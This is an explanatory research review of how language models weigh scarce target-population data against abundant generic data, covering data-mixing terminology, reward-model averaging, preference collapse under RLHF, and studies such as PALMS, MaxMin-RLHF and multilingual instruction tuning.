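# Whose behaviour a model follows when scarce target-population data is mixed with abundant generic data

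## The problem, and how to measure which source a model follows

Language models learn how to behave from examples, but developers rarely have enough examples from the people they are building for. They therefore train one model on both a small sample from the intended users, language, culture or set of values (the target data) and a large general corpus or preference set (the generic data). Research on data mixtures, multilingual training, and cultural and demographic alignment is relevant to how closely the model's behaviour then matches the target data.

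Suppose a developer wants an assistant for one country's public services. Volunteers there have supplied 5,000 conversations showing the style they prefer, with formal address and short replies. The developer also has a million generic conversations in which the assistant is chatty and uses first names. The volunteers' conversations make up about half a percent of the total, but the developer can't predict from that share alone whether the finished assistant will greet people formally.

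Proportions like these are realistic. The fine-tuning set in *SmolLM2* (2025), which documents a small open language model, holds 1.1 million examples, of which only 2,380 (about 0.2%) are everyday conversations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was a considerable effort that collected 8,011 conversations with language models from 1,396 participants, but these would still make up less than 1% of a million-conversation mix.

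### Where the mixing happens

Developers train a model in stages, and they can mix data in every one of them.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mixing means deciding how many tokens to draw from each source, and the Olmo team included its best web documents up to seven times. A shorter round, called midtraining, then used 100 billion tokens chosen mainly to strengthen particular skills such as mathematics and code. The team still drew 22.5% of these tokens from good-quality general web pages, to keep the data from shifting too far. Feeding generic data back in during training on target data is called replay.

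Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on prompts paired with replies written by a person or a stronger model, and the model learns to produce those replies. The mix at this stage is a list of datasets and the number of examples from each. Olmo 3's chat model was fine-tuned on 2,152,112 prompts, of which 99,987 (4.6%) came from a multilingual collection called Aya.

In preference tuning, each prompt comes with two replies and a judgement of which is better, and training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. Developers mix data at this stage by pooling comparisons from several sources. A source's share can change between fine-tuning and preference tuning. For example, Aya supplied 2.5% of Olmo 3's preference prompts, slightly more than half its share in fine-tuning.

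Some developers use the verdicts to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The larger the difference between two replies' scores, the higher the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring one. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. They can mix target and generic data both in the comparisons used to train the reward model and in the prompts used to train the language model. If the prompts come from target users but the reward model was trained on generic verdicts, the language model learns to answer the target users' questions according to the preferences in the generic data.

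The generic verdicts can come from a language model instead of people. For *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 models, GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. That recipe also used direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The order of the training stages has been stable. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same sequence as Olmo 3, ending with reinforcement learning.

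### Share, number, repetition and weight

"Giving the target data more weight" is an ambiguous phrase. It can refer to the share, the fraction of training examples or tokens that come from the target data. It can also refer to the number of distinct target examples, or to repetition, meaning how many times the model sees each one. In the strict sense, weight is a multiplier on the loss (the error score that training drives down) for each target example. The developer with 5,000 conversations can change these separately:

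| What the developer does | Distinct target examples | Times the model sees each | Share of examples | Weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes everything once | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Draws target examples ten times as often | 5,000 | 10 | 4.8% | 1 |
| Multiplies the loss on target examples by ten | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Collects 45,000 more target conversations | 50,000 | 1 | 4.8% | 1 |
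| Discards 900,000 generic conversations | 5,000 | 1 | 4.8% | 1 |

If all conversations are equally long and equally hard to predict, the target data contributes 4.8% of the total loss in every row except the first. The training runs are still very different. Only the run with newly collected conversations contains new information about the users, and the run with discarded data is about a tenth as long as the others. Drawing target examples at a higher rate than their natural share of the data is called upsampling.

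Data that makes up a tiny share of a training mix can still be heavily repeated, and *Tulu 3* is an extreme example. Its fine-tuning mix includes 24 prompts with hand-written answers. The developers entered each prompt ten times and trained on the whole mix twice, so the model saw each one twenty times. These prompts are among the most repeated examples in the mix, yet they account for only 240 of its 939,344 entries, or about one in 3,900.

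*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives repetition as r = h × D_total / D_target, where h is the target data's share of the mixture, D_total is the number of tokens in the whole run and D_target is the number of distinct target tokens. In a run of 10 billion tokens, a 5% share means 500 million target tokens. The model trains on each target token once if the pool holds 500 million distinct tokens, or ten times if it holds 50 million. The same share can therefore be harmless for one developer and lead to rote memorisation for another.

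The terminology can be confusing because two papers use "weight" for what this report calls a share, not for a multiplier on the loss. Sedova and colleagues call h the "target weight". Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, optimise "domain weights", which they define as each domain's tokens divided by all tokens.

Upsampling and weighting are easy to confuse because including an example twice looks like the same operation as doubling its loss. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two are equivalent if every training step uses the entire dataset. Real training steps use small random batches, so copies of an example are spread over many batches, whereas a heavily weighted example appears rarely and causes a large update when it does. In the paper's translation experiments, models trained with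 upsampling learned faster but also overfitted more readily, meaning that their performance on unseen text in the scarce language began to get worse.

If a developer doesn't set weights for the target and generic data, the way the software averages the loss determines them. For example, if a batch contains a target reply of 50 tokens and a generic reply of 450, and every token is equally hard to predict, the target reply supplies 10% of the loss when the software averages over all tokens, but half when it averages within each reply first. *Tulu 3* reports that a common software library switched between these rules depending on how it split up the batches. The paper settled on weighting all tokens equally, which it found generally worked better. Under that rule, users who prefer short answers have less influence per conversation than users who prefer long ones.

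### The degree of tracking

To compare studies, it helps to have one number for where a mixed model lies between its two sources. Pick a behaviour with a numerical score and train three models from the same starting point: one on the generic data, one on the target data and one on the mix. Then

degree of tracking = (mixed − generic-only) / (target-only − generic-only).

A value of 0 means the mixed model behaves like the generic-only model, and 1 means it behaves like the target-only model. This scale is for comparing the studies that follow and is not an established measure of whose behaviour a model follows.

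Suppose the behaviour is formal address. The generic-only model uses it in 20% of replies, the target-only model in 80% and the mixed model in 35%. The degree of tracking is (35 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 15/60 = 0.25. If target data made up 5% of the mix, proportional tracking would give 0.05, or formal address in 23% of replies. The target data would then have five times the influence its share suggests, but the mixed model would still be much closer to the generic-only model. The same result could therefore support the claim that small samples are powerful or the claim that they are swamped.

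Ratios of this form are common in neighbouring fields. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) trained image classifiers on one kind of picture and tested them on another. On street photographs of house numbers, a classifier trained only on synthetic digits was right 86.65% of the time, and one trained on the real photographs was right 92.44% of the time. The paper's method reached 90.48%, which the paper reports as covering 66.1% of the gap. Work on whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels uses the same ratio under the name "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the three models involved: the weak supervisor, the strong student that learns from it, and a strong model trained on correct labels.

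The ratio can exceed 1 or lose its meaning, and both have happened in that second field. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a student scored 21.8%, against a floor of 11.4% and a supposed ceiling of 19.6%, which gives a ratio of 127%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) left the ratio out for one pair of models because the weak model scored 0.894, above the ceiling of 0.891.

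Ordinary noise also swamps the measurement when there is a very small gap between the reference models. *Tulu 3* reports that its 70-billion-parameter model's average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 when the fine-tuning was repeated with three random seeds. If the reference models were only four points apart, that 2.6-point difference would change the degree of tracking by 0.65.

The more practical difficulty is that few studies train both reference models. Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate datasets by training on an even mix of each dataset and web text, then comparing the result with a run on web text alone. This gives the numerator of the fraction but not the denominator. *SmolLM2* also lacks the denominator. Its model scored 19.9 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, when trained on general instruction data alone, and 47.1 when MetaMathQA, a mathematics dataset, made up 20% of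 the mix. The 27-point gain is large, but without a model trained on mathematics alone, we can't tell whether it covers most of the gap between the two reference models or a third of it. *Tulu 3* comes closer, because it trained specialised models for single skills to estimate the best score achievable on each.

Where a target-only model exists, it shows what the target data teaches by itself, and a few thousand conversations may teach the model badly. A degree of tracking of 1 means "as good as training on the sample alone", which could be some way short of what the target population wants.

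A model also doesn't follow its target data to the same degree in every behaviour. When *Tulu 3* removed the safety data from its mix, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. Removing a set of real user conversations lowered a measure of chat quality from 12.4 to 7.5 and raised the safety score. Adding data has similarly uneven effects. When Ettinger and colleagues added data on following precise instructions to a base mix of 100,000 examples, the score on that skill rose from 61.7 to 74.1, but a coding score dropped from 23.2 to 14.6. These tests mostly measure skills rather than manners or values, but there is little reason to expect the effects on values to be more uniform. Anyone who claims that a model "follows" its target data should therefore specify which behaviour they mean.

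### Three views

One view is that the model follows the larger source, so its behaviour roughly reflects the proportions of its data. Experiments that vary the ratio of majority to minority examples seem to support this. A second view is that a small targeted sample is enough, because a model that has already learned a great deal needs only a few good examples to settle how it should act. This idea owes much to a 2021 study of fine-tuning on a very small sample. The third view is that the model keeps both behaviours, and the prompt determines which one appears.

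*Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026) illustrates this last possibility with a small experiment. The training data mixed a small amount of mathematical text with text from another field, and the model writes by filling in a scrambled sequence. Without a prompt, the model produced text from the other field at the rate that such text appeared in training. About four tokens of mathematics were enough to make it write mathematics instead. A cue is a feature of the prompt that has this effect. This model's degree of tracking would be close to the target data's share if measured without a cue and far higher if measured with one, so the test prompts matter as much as the training mix.

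The views predict different effects from changes a developer can make. If each source's influence depends on its share of the data, multiplying both sources by ten should change nothing, and adding generic data to a fixed target sample should steadily reduce the sample's influence. If a small target sample is enough, the number of good target examples should matter most, and extra generic data should do little damage. If the prompt determines which source the model follows, both of those effects should shrink once the test prompts resemble the target data, and the most informative comparison is between one model's answers with and without a cue.

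They also differ on remedies. Upsampling and weighting look most useful to someone who thinks the proportions of the data determine which source the model follows, though neither adds new information about the users. Timing could explain part of the disagreement, since the 2021 study trained on its sample after generic pretraining, whereas the ratio experiments used both sources in the same run.

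## The view that the larger source wins

Preference tuning is the strongest case for this view. A reward model gives each reply a single score, so when target users and generic annotators disagree about which of two replies is better, the scores can't match both groups' preferences. The reply preferred by the group that supplied more of the judgments usually scores higher.

### Why one reward model learns an average

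Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into predicted verdicts. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

q = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

The gap between the rewards is therefore ln(q / (1 − q)).

Suppose a share s of the comparisons comes from target users, who prefer A with probability t. The rest come from generic annotators, who prefer A with probability g. If nothing in the data marks who gave which verdict, the training process sees only the overall fraction of verdicts for A:

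p = s × t + (1 − s) × g.

Training minimises the average loss, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p. The reward model therefore learns to predict the share-weighted average of the two groups' preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for any number of groups.

If target users prefer A 90% of the time, generic annotators prefer it 30% of the time, and target data makes up 5% of the comparisons, the reward model predicts a preference rate of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33. Its degree of tracking is (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.05, which is exactly the target data's share. The two are equal for any target rate t and generic rate g that differ. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't change the average. This assumes that the prompt contains no cue to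 who is asking. With such a cue, the reward model could learn a different answer for each group.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how badly the shared reward model must fit a group. The distance between the shared model's parameters and those that would suit the group is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D,

where η is the group's share and D is a cap on the size of the features from which the model computes its scores. The term ε measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, it is the difference between the probabilities they give to the same verdict. The bound rises as the group's share falls, but only slowly: 1 − η goes from 0.5 for a group that supplies half the data to 1 for a group that supplies almost none, so the bound at most doubles. Distinctiveness matters more, because a group that agrees with everyone else has a bound of zero however small it is.

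A second theorem extends this to the finished language model and gives a lower bound on the reward the group loses. In that proof, Chakraborty and colleagues square the parameter distance but not ε(1 − η), so the printed bound is too strong. Correcting the error weakens the bound but doesn't change its direction.

### From an average to near-total loss

Standard reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that penalty has strength β, the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the language model instead gave each answer as often as the reward model predicted people would prefer it, a group with 20% of the verdicts would still see its answer in 20% of replies.

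If a prompt has two possible answers, and 80% of annotators prefer A and 20% prefer B, the reward gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model's odds for A are e^(ln 4 / β) = 4^(1/β).

| Penalty strength β | Odds of A to B | Replies that give B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 256 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | about a million to 1 | 0.0001% |

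The preference data is the same in every row, but changing one training setting lowers the degree of tracking from 0.2 to about a millionth, measured against a generic-only model that always gives A and a target-only model that always gives B. In preference tuning, then, "the larger source wins" can mean two things. The reward model follows the sources in proportion to their size, while the language model trained on it can follow the majority almost completely.

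Even a narrow majority can dominate a model's replies. With a 51/49 split in favour of A, A appears in about 60% of replies when the penalty weight β is 0.1 and 98% when it is 0.01. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that with no penalty, the best model gives the majority's answer every time. They call the extreme case, in which training virtually disregards minority preferences, "preference collapse".

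Xiao and colleagues also show that the penalty adds its own bias, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the starting model rarely gives both replies equal probability. At β = 1, a starting model that favours A by 99 to 1 turns the 80/20 split into odds of 396 to 1 for A. If it favours B by 99 to 1, the trained model gives B about 96% of the time, although 80% of annotators prefer A. What the model learned earlier can therefore outweigh the larger source of preference data. When they sampled pairs of replies from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that reply length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers a reply's probability.

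Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many replies. The model that maximises the new objective has the same preferences as the reward model, so an 80/20 preference stays 80/20. The first version made OPT-1.3B's text too unpredictable to be useful. A second version applied the bonus only to replies that were plausible under the starting model. It reduced a measure of the mismatch between the language model's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. More than half of the mismatch remained in both cases. Even a perfect match would only restore the minority to its share of the data.

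### The 2024 experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect of group size on a reward model built from Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, instructing it to choose replies that an elementary school student could easily understand for one group and replies that only a PhD student in the field could understand for the other. They varied the ratio of users in the two groups, trained one reward model on each mix and measured how often it picked the reply that each group preferred.

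| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so accuracy for the minority was below chance as soon as it was outnumbered two to one. About three-quarters of the total drop in accuracy came at that first step, and going from 2:1 to 10:1 lowered it by only another 7 points. Averaging explains the sudden drop, because accuracy depends on which reply gets the higher score, and a two-to-one average already puts the majority's choice ahead on most disputed pairs. A measure of the gap between the scores would probably have changed more gradually.

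The experiment has clear limits. GPT-4 following a one-line instruction is more consistent than a real population, and the two instructions were close to direct opposites. Each group had only 30 training users, so at 10:1 the minority can have had at most three. The minority's share and its number of examples fell together, so we can't separate their effects. The experiment included no reward model trained on the minority alone, so we can't calculate a degree of tracking.

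A smaller test used GPT-2, an old model by then, to write film reviews. The majority, with 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Both sets of preferences were artificial. A sentiment classifier chose the preferred reviews for the majority, and length determined them for the minority. After training with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. This result is more worrying than the one with opposed groups, because a short positive review would have satisfied everyone.

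Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a two-step remedy. The first step trains a separate reward model for each group without knowing in advance which users belong to which group. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users and repeats. In the experiments, this sorted every user correctly after four rounds. The second step trains the language model, at each update, on the reward of whichever group it currently serves worst. The method is called "max-min" because it maximises the minimum reward. Group-robust preference training applies a similar principle by giving more weight to comparisons from the worst-served group.

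The researchers then compared the trained models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 judging on behalf of each group. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons the trained models won. In the 10:1 column, the smaller group's figure is second.

| What the two groups want | Max-min | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / PhD-level | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
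| Concise / very informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The max-min model beat the original for all six groups, while the single reward model trained on a 10:1 mix fell below 50% for every minority. With 50 prompts, a gap of two or three points may be due to a single reply, so the small advantage over the 1:1 mix is weak evidence. The gaps of 10 to 15 points for the minorities are more convincing because they appear in all three pairs. But the method needs several comparisons from each user, a record of who made them, and a guess at the number of groups.

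### What pooled verdicts leave out

With two possible answers, a reward model can reproduce the average verdict exactly. With three or more, one score per answer often can't match the average verdict for every pair at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that if training compares all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison against the other answers. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of voting theory in machine learning, treat this result as established.

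Borda count doesn't always favour the larger group. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, even though most annotators prefer A. In this example, the majority would have to supply more than two-thirds of the comparisons for A to score highest.

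The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to like B least, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Pooled verdicts also ignore how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. For example, if mentioning the grant makes 80% of students worse off by 0.1 units each and the other 20% better off by 10 units each, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.92 units, but four out of five verdicts still go against mentioning it.

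The same researchers studied a real mixture, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, so the degree of tracking can be calculated. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the helpfulness-only model scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness-only model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model therefore tracked the harmlessness data to a degree of 0.56, close to the one-half share of that data in the mixture.

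On ordinary requests, the combined model picked the more helpful reply 68.2% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the harmlessness-only model and 72.6% for the helpfulness-only model. That is a degree of 0.81 towards the helpfulness data. If the combined model had landed midway between those two models on all requests, both figures would have been near 0.5. A plausible explanation is that harmful and ordinary requests look different, so the reward model partly learned which standard to apply to which prompt.

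To remedy this, Siththaranjan and colleagues predicted a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one. When they ranked replies by the low end of that range, the rate of harmful choices fell to 13.4%, with little loss of helpfulness.

The 2024 experiments raised the concern that minorities lose out. A year later, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked whether standard preference tuning at least serves users well on average, and found that it may not. They define distortion as the best average benefit that any permitted model could give users, divided by the average benefit that the trained model gives them, in the worst case. The results depend on how sharply people's choices follow their real benefit. Call this sharpness b. (The paper writes it as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty strength above.)

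When the model can move any distance from its starting point, the distortion of standard preference tuning is at least about b. When it has to stay close, distortion can grow exponentially with b, and for some ways of choosing which replies to compare it has no upper limit. Nash learning, an alternative, looks for a model whose replies are preferred at least half the time over those of any other permitted model, and its distortion is only about b/2. No method can guarantee less if each user provides a single comparison. At b = 5, even that guarantee allows the average user to get only about 40% of the attainable benefit. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how often real populations come near them.

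Their analysis gives the same bounds for direct preference optimisation, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) also argue in *A-IPO* that direct preference optimisation tends towards majority views, because no single scoring function can satisfy groups that want opposite things. Their method infers the user's intention from the prompt and trains the model to act on it.

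### When the share matters little

Most of these results concern groups that disagree. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much that disagreement matters for rules that rank items by a weighted sum of their features, a much simpler case than a language model. Each group has its own preferred weights, which we can picture as an arrow. The angle between two groups' arrows is 0 degrees if their preferences are identical, 90 degrees if they are unrelated and 180 degrees if they are exact opposites. If the items' features are spread evenly in all directions, two rules rank a random pair of items the same way with probability 1 − angle/180.

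The researchers varied the majority's share from 51% to 95% and the angle from 0 to 180 degrees. They checked whether each group agreed with the final ranking on at least its proportional share of pairs. Up to 90 degrees, both groups exceeded that share under every method of combining the weights. As the angle approached 180 degrees, the ordinary average of the weights reduced the minority's agreement to zero.

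That test is easy for a small group to pass. A group with a 20% share needs to agree with only 20% of the rankings, and a random ranking would give it 50%. The agreement formula allows a closer look at what ordinary averaging does:

| Angle between groups | Pairs on which the groups already agree | Minority's agreement, 49% share | Minority's agreement, 20% share | Minority's agreement, 5% share | Degree of tracking, 20% share |
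|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 83% | 91% | 87% | 84% | 0.20 |
| 60° | 67% | 83% | 73% | 68% | 0.18 |
| 90° | 50% | 74% | 58% | 52% | 0.16 |
| 120° | 33% | 66% | 41% | 35% | 0.12 |
| 150° | 17% | 56% | 22% | 18% | 0.06 |
| 180° | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Shrinking the minority from 49% to 5% of the population lowers its agreement by 7 percentage points at 30 degrees and by 38 at 150 degrees. When the groups broadly agree, the minority's share seems harmless because few pairs are in dispute, but the last column shows that a 20% minority still wins only about a fifth of those. As preferences become more opposed, more pairs are disputed and the minority wins a smaller fraction of them.

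The 90-degree row also fits the film-review experiment, in which one group cared about tone and the other about length. A minority with a 20% share would agree with the combined ranking on 58% of pairs, which passes the proportional test but is little better than chance.

On real data, the groups were fairly close. Baharav and colleagues used people's choices about self-driving car dilemmas, kidney transplants and food donations. The average angle between two voters' weights (or two countries', in the car data) was 21, 57 and 62 degrees respectively. Every method of combining the weights gave similar results, and even the worst-served voters agreed with the ranking far more often than their share required. But when the researchers kept only the two features that divided voters most, ordinary averaging gave the worst-served voters 0.3 times their proportional share of agreement in the kidney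 data and 0.4 times in the car data. So a minority can lose heavily on the few questions that divide a population, even if the population appears to agree overall.

Even a single fixed rule can preserve some of the minority's influence. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which minimises the squared angles to the groups' arrows. For two directly opposed groups with shares of 80% and 20%, it points 36 degrees away from the majority's arrow, so it agrees with the majority on 80% of pairs and with the minority on 20%. They prove that it gives every group at least its proportional share of agreement when features are spread evenly. Nobody has yet shown that it works for the reward model of a large language model, whose scores aren't a simple weighted sum of known features.

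How much a minority loses also depends on whether it can accept the majority's answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge replies to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three replies and was shown to three participants, who could accept any number of them. For 79% of prompts, at least two replies had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard a reply that most raters accepted. One of the paper's examples is the date of the country's independence, which could be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

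The 79% figure is weaker evidence of hidden disagreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted them at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, and a real one would score the runner-up instead of discarding it. Their data does show that people often accept several answers, which a forced choice between two replies can't record. Someone who chooses B may find A unacceptable or may be happy with either, and the reward model treats both choices alike.

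## The view that a small targeted sample is enough

The case for small samples began with an experiment in which eighty short texts visibly changed how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered sensitive questions. Later studies found similar effects for languages, moral values and political opinions, though few of them mixed the small sample with a larger one.

### Eighty texts for GPT-3

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison set out to give GPT-3 a chosen set of values. They picked eight sensitive topics, including health, injustice and terrorism, and wrote down how the model should treat each. On personal appearance, for example, it should present beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy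 questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and only ten targeted topics the model had handled badly.

OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes a dataset of about 120KB, roughly one five-millionth the size of GPT-3's 570GB of training text.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on the 80 texts. They also fine-tuned control models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, which matched the texts in length but took no stance. All the models answered 40 test questions three times each. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it.

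The values-targeted models scored higher on all eight topics, and the improvement grew with model size. For the largest model, the average rating across topics rose from about 2.9 to 3.9. Ratings rose from 2.55 to 4.35 on human appearance and behaviour, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. An automatic toxicity score showed a similar pattern with size. The largest original model had the worst score and the largest values-targeted model had the best, with the control models in between.

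These models weren't just repeating their training answers, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among the 80 training questions. But the control texts were passages of prose, while the values-targeted texts were questions with answers, like the test. GPT-3 had no training as an assistant and often rambled. When asked how to treat cancer, it produced a confused diet plan, while the values-targeted model advised seeing a doctor. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer questions sensibly, which 80 careful answers on neutral subjects might also have taught.

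### A few dozen examples in a real mixture

GPT-3 was fine-tuned on the 80 texts alone. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, mixed a small sample with a large one in a single fine-tuning run. They took 4,640 English instructions with replies and machine-translated them into 11 other languages. They kept the total number of examples fixed, split a chosen percentage evenly among all 12 languages, and left the rest in English. At 1%, the mix contained 40 non-English examples, or fewer than four per language.

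A larger language model judges each mixed model against one fine-tuned entirely on the language being tested, picking the better of their two replies. A score of 50 means the two models do equally well overall, which corresponds to a degree of tracking of about 1.

Those 40 examples significantly improved replies in the non-English languages. In a second experiment, with only six training languages, a 1% share also improved replies in the six languages missing from the fine-tuning data. When Shaham and colleagues split the examples equally among all 12 languages, the mixed model matched or beat the single-language model in 8 of them. Each language made up about 8% of the examples, so its degree of tracking was roughly twelve times its share.

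Training ran for up to 2,000 steps of 128 examples, so each of the 40 examples could appear more than 50 times. But the English examples were repeated just as often and still outnumbered the others by about a hundred to one.

In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) asked a related question about models with far less multilingual pretraining. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2, whose pretraining text was more than 90% English, on 3,200 conversations. Starting from an all-English set, they replaced 200 at a time with conversations in another language. Another language model graded the replies for helpfulness and gave the lowest grade to any reply in the wrong language.

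Adding one language, at about 6% of the data, sharply raised helpfulness in most of the other languages tested. Helpfulness levelled off once the mix contained three languages, including English, though the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 generally needed only two. English performance didn't suffer, and adding the tested language itself typically brought no further significant gain. A model could therefore get better at answering in Swedish because its fine-tuning data included some Spanish.

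That last result suggests that the added conversations mainly taught Llama 2 to reply in the language of the question. The model could already write Swedish, but English-only fine-tuning had made it less likely to. The improvement was much smaller or absent on tasks where the reply's language hardly mattered, such as multiple-choice questions.

Both studies show that a small share of the training mix can have a large effect, but the sources they mixed barely conflicted. Shaham and colleagues' non-English examples were translations from the same collection as the English ones, so thousands of English examples taught the model to reply well in any language. The test question also showed which language the user wanted. A developer whose target users want formal replies, but whose generic data is full of chatty ones, has a harder problem because the two sources conflict.

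### From survey answers and economics to other behaviour

More recently, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Survey-to-Behavior*, tested whether changing a model's answers to a questionnaire about values would also change its behaviour elsewhere. They wrote 594 statements expressing 20 human values, such as achievement, tradition and personal security, and combined them with different question wordings to make 16,000 survey items. The model rated each statement from 1 to 6.

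In each of the main runs, the researchers lowered the ratings for one value and kept the model's own ratings for the other 19. On average, the items with lowered ratings made up a twentieth of the survey. The remaining items didn't contradict them, because they concerned other values. The researchers trained a comparison model the same way, with all of its own ratings unchanged.

The researchers then tested the models on moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one example, someone refuses to lend money to a struggling friend because of their own recent debt. A model that gives less weight to personal security should judge the refusal more harshly. The researchers also had models play 134 text-based adventure games that record how often a player seeks power or harms others. For the games, they changed several ratings at once, lowering those for power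 and wealth and setting those for concern for others fairly high.

| Effect of the survey training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in ratings of unseen statements about the lowered value | 2.03 | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| Average change in ratings for the other values | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Shift towards the expected verdict on dilemmas, in percentage points | 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
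| Change in power-seeking in the games | +2% | −20% | +0.3% |

All three models learned the survey about equally well, but only Qwen3's behaviour changed much. Its power-seeking fell by 20%, from a level far above the other two models' to one still slightly above theirs.

Survey ratings also poorly predicted verdicts on individual values. Falcon3's ratings for personal security fell by 2.23 points, yet its verdicts on the related dilemmas moved 6.4 points in the wrong direction. For Qwen3, the same value produced the largest shift, at 34.4 points. Nie and colleagues attribute one consistent failure to a mismatch in content. Their statements about getting along with others dealt with politeness, such as saying please and thank you, while the dilemmas on that value involved family conflicts and personal boundaries.

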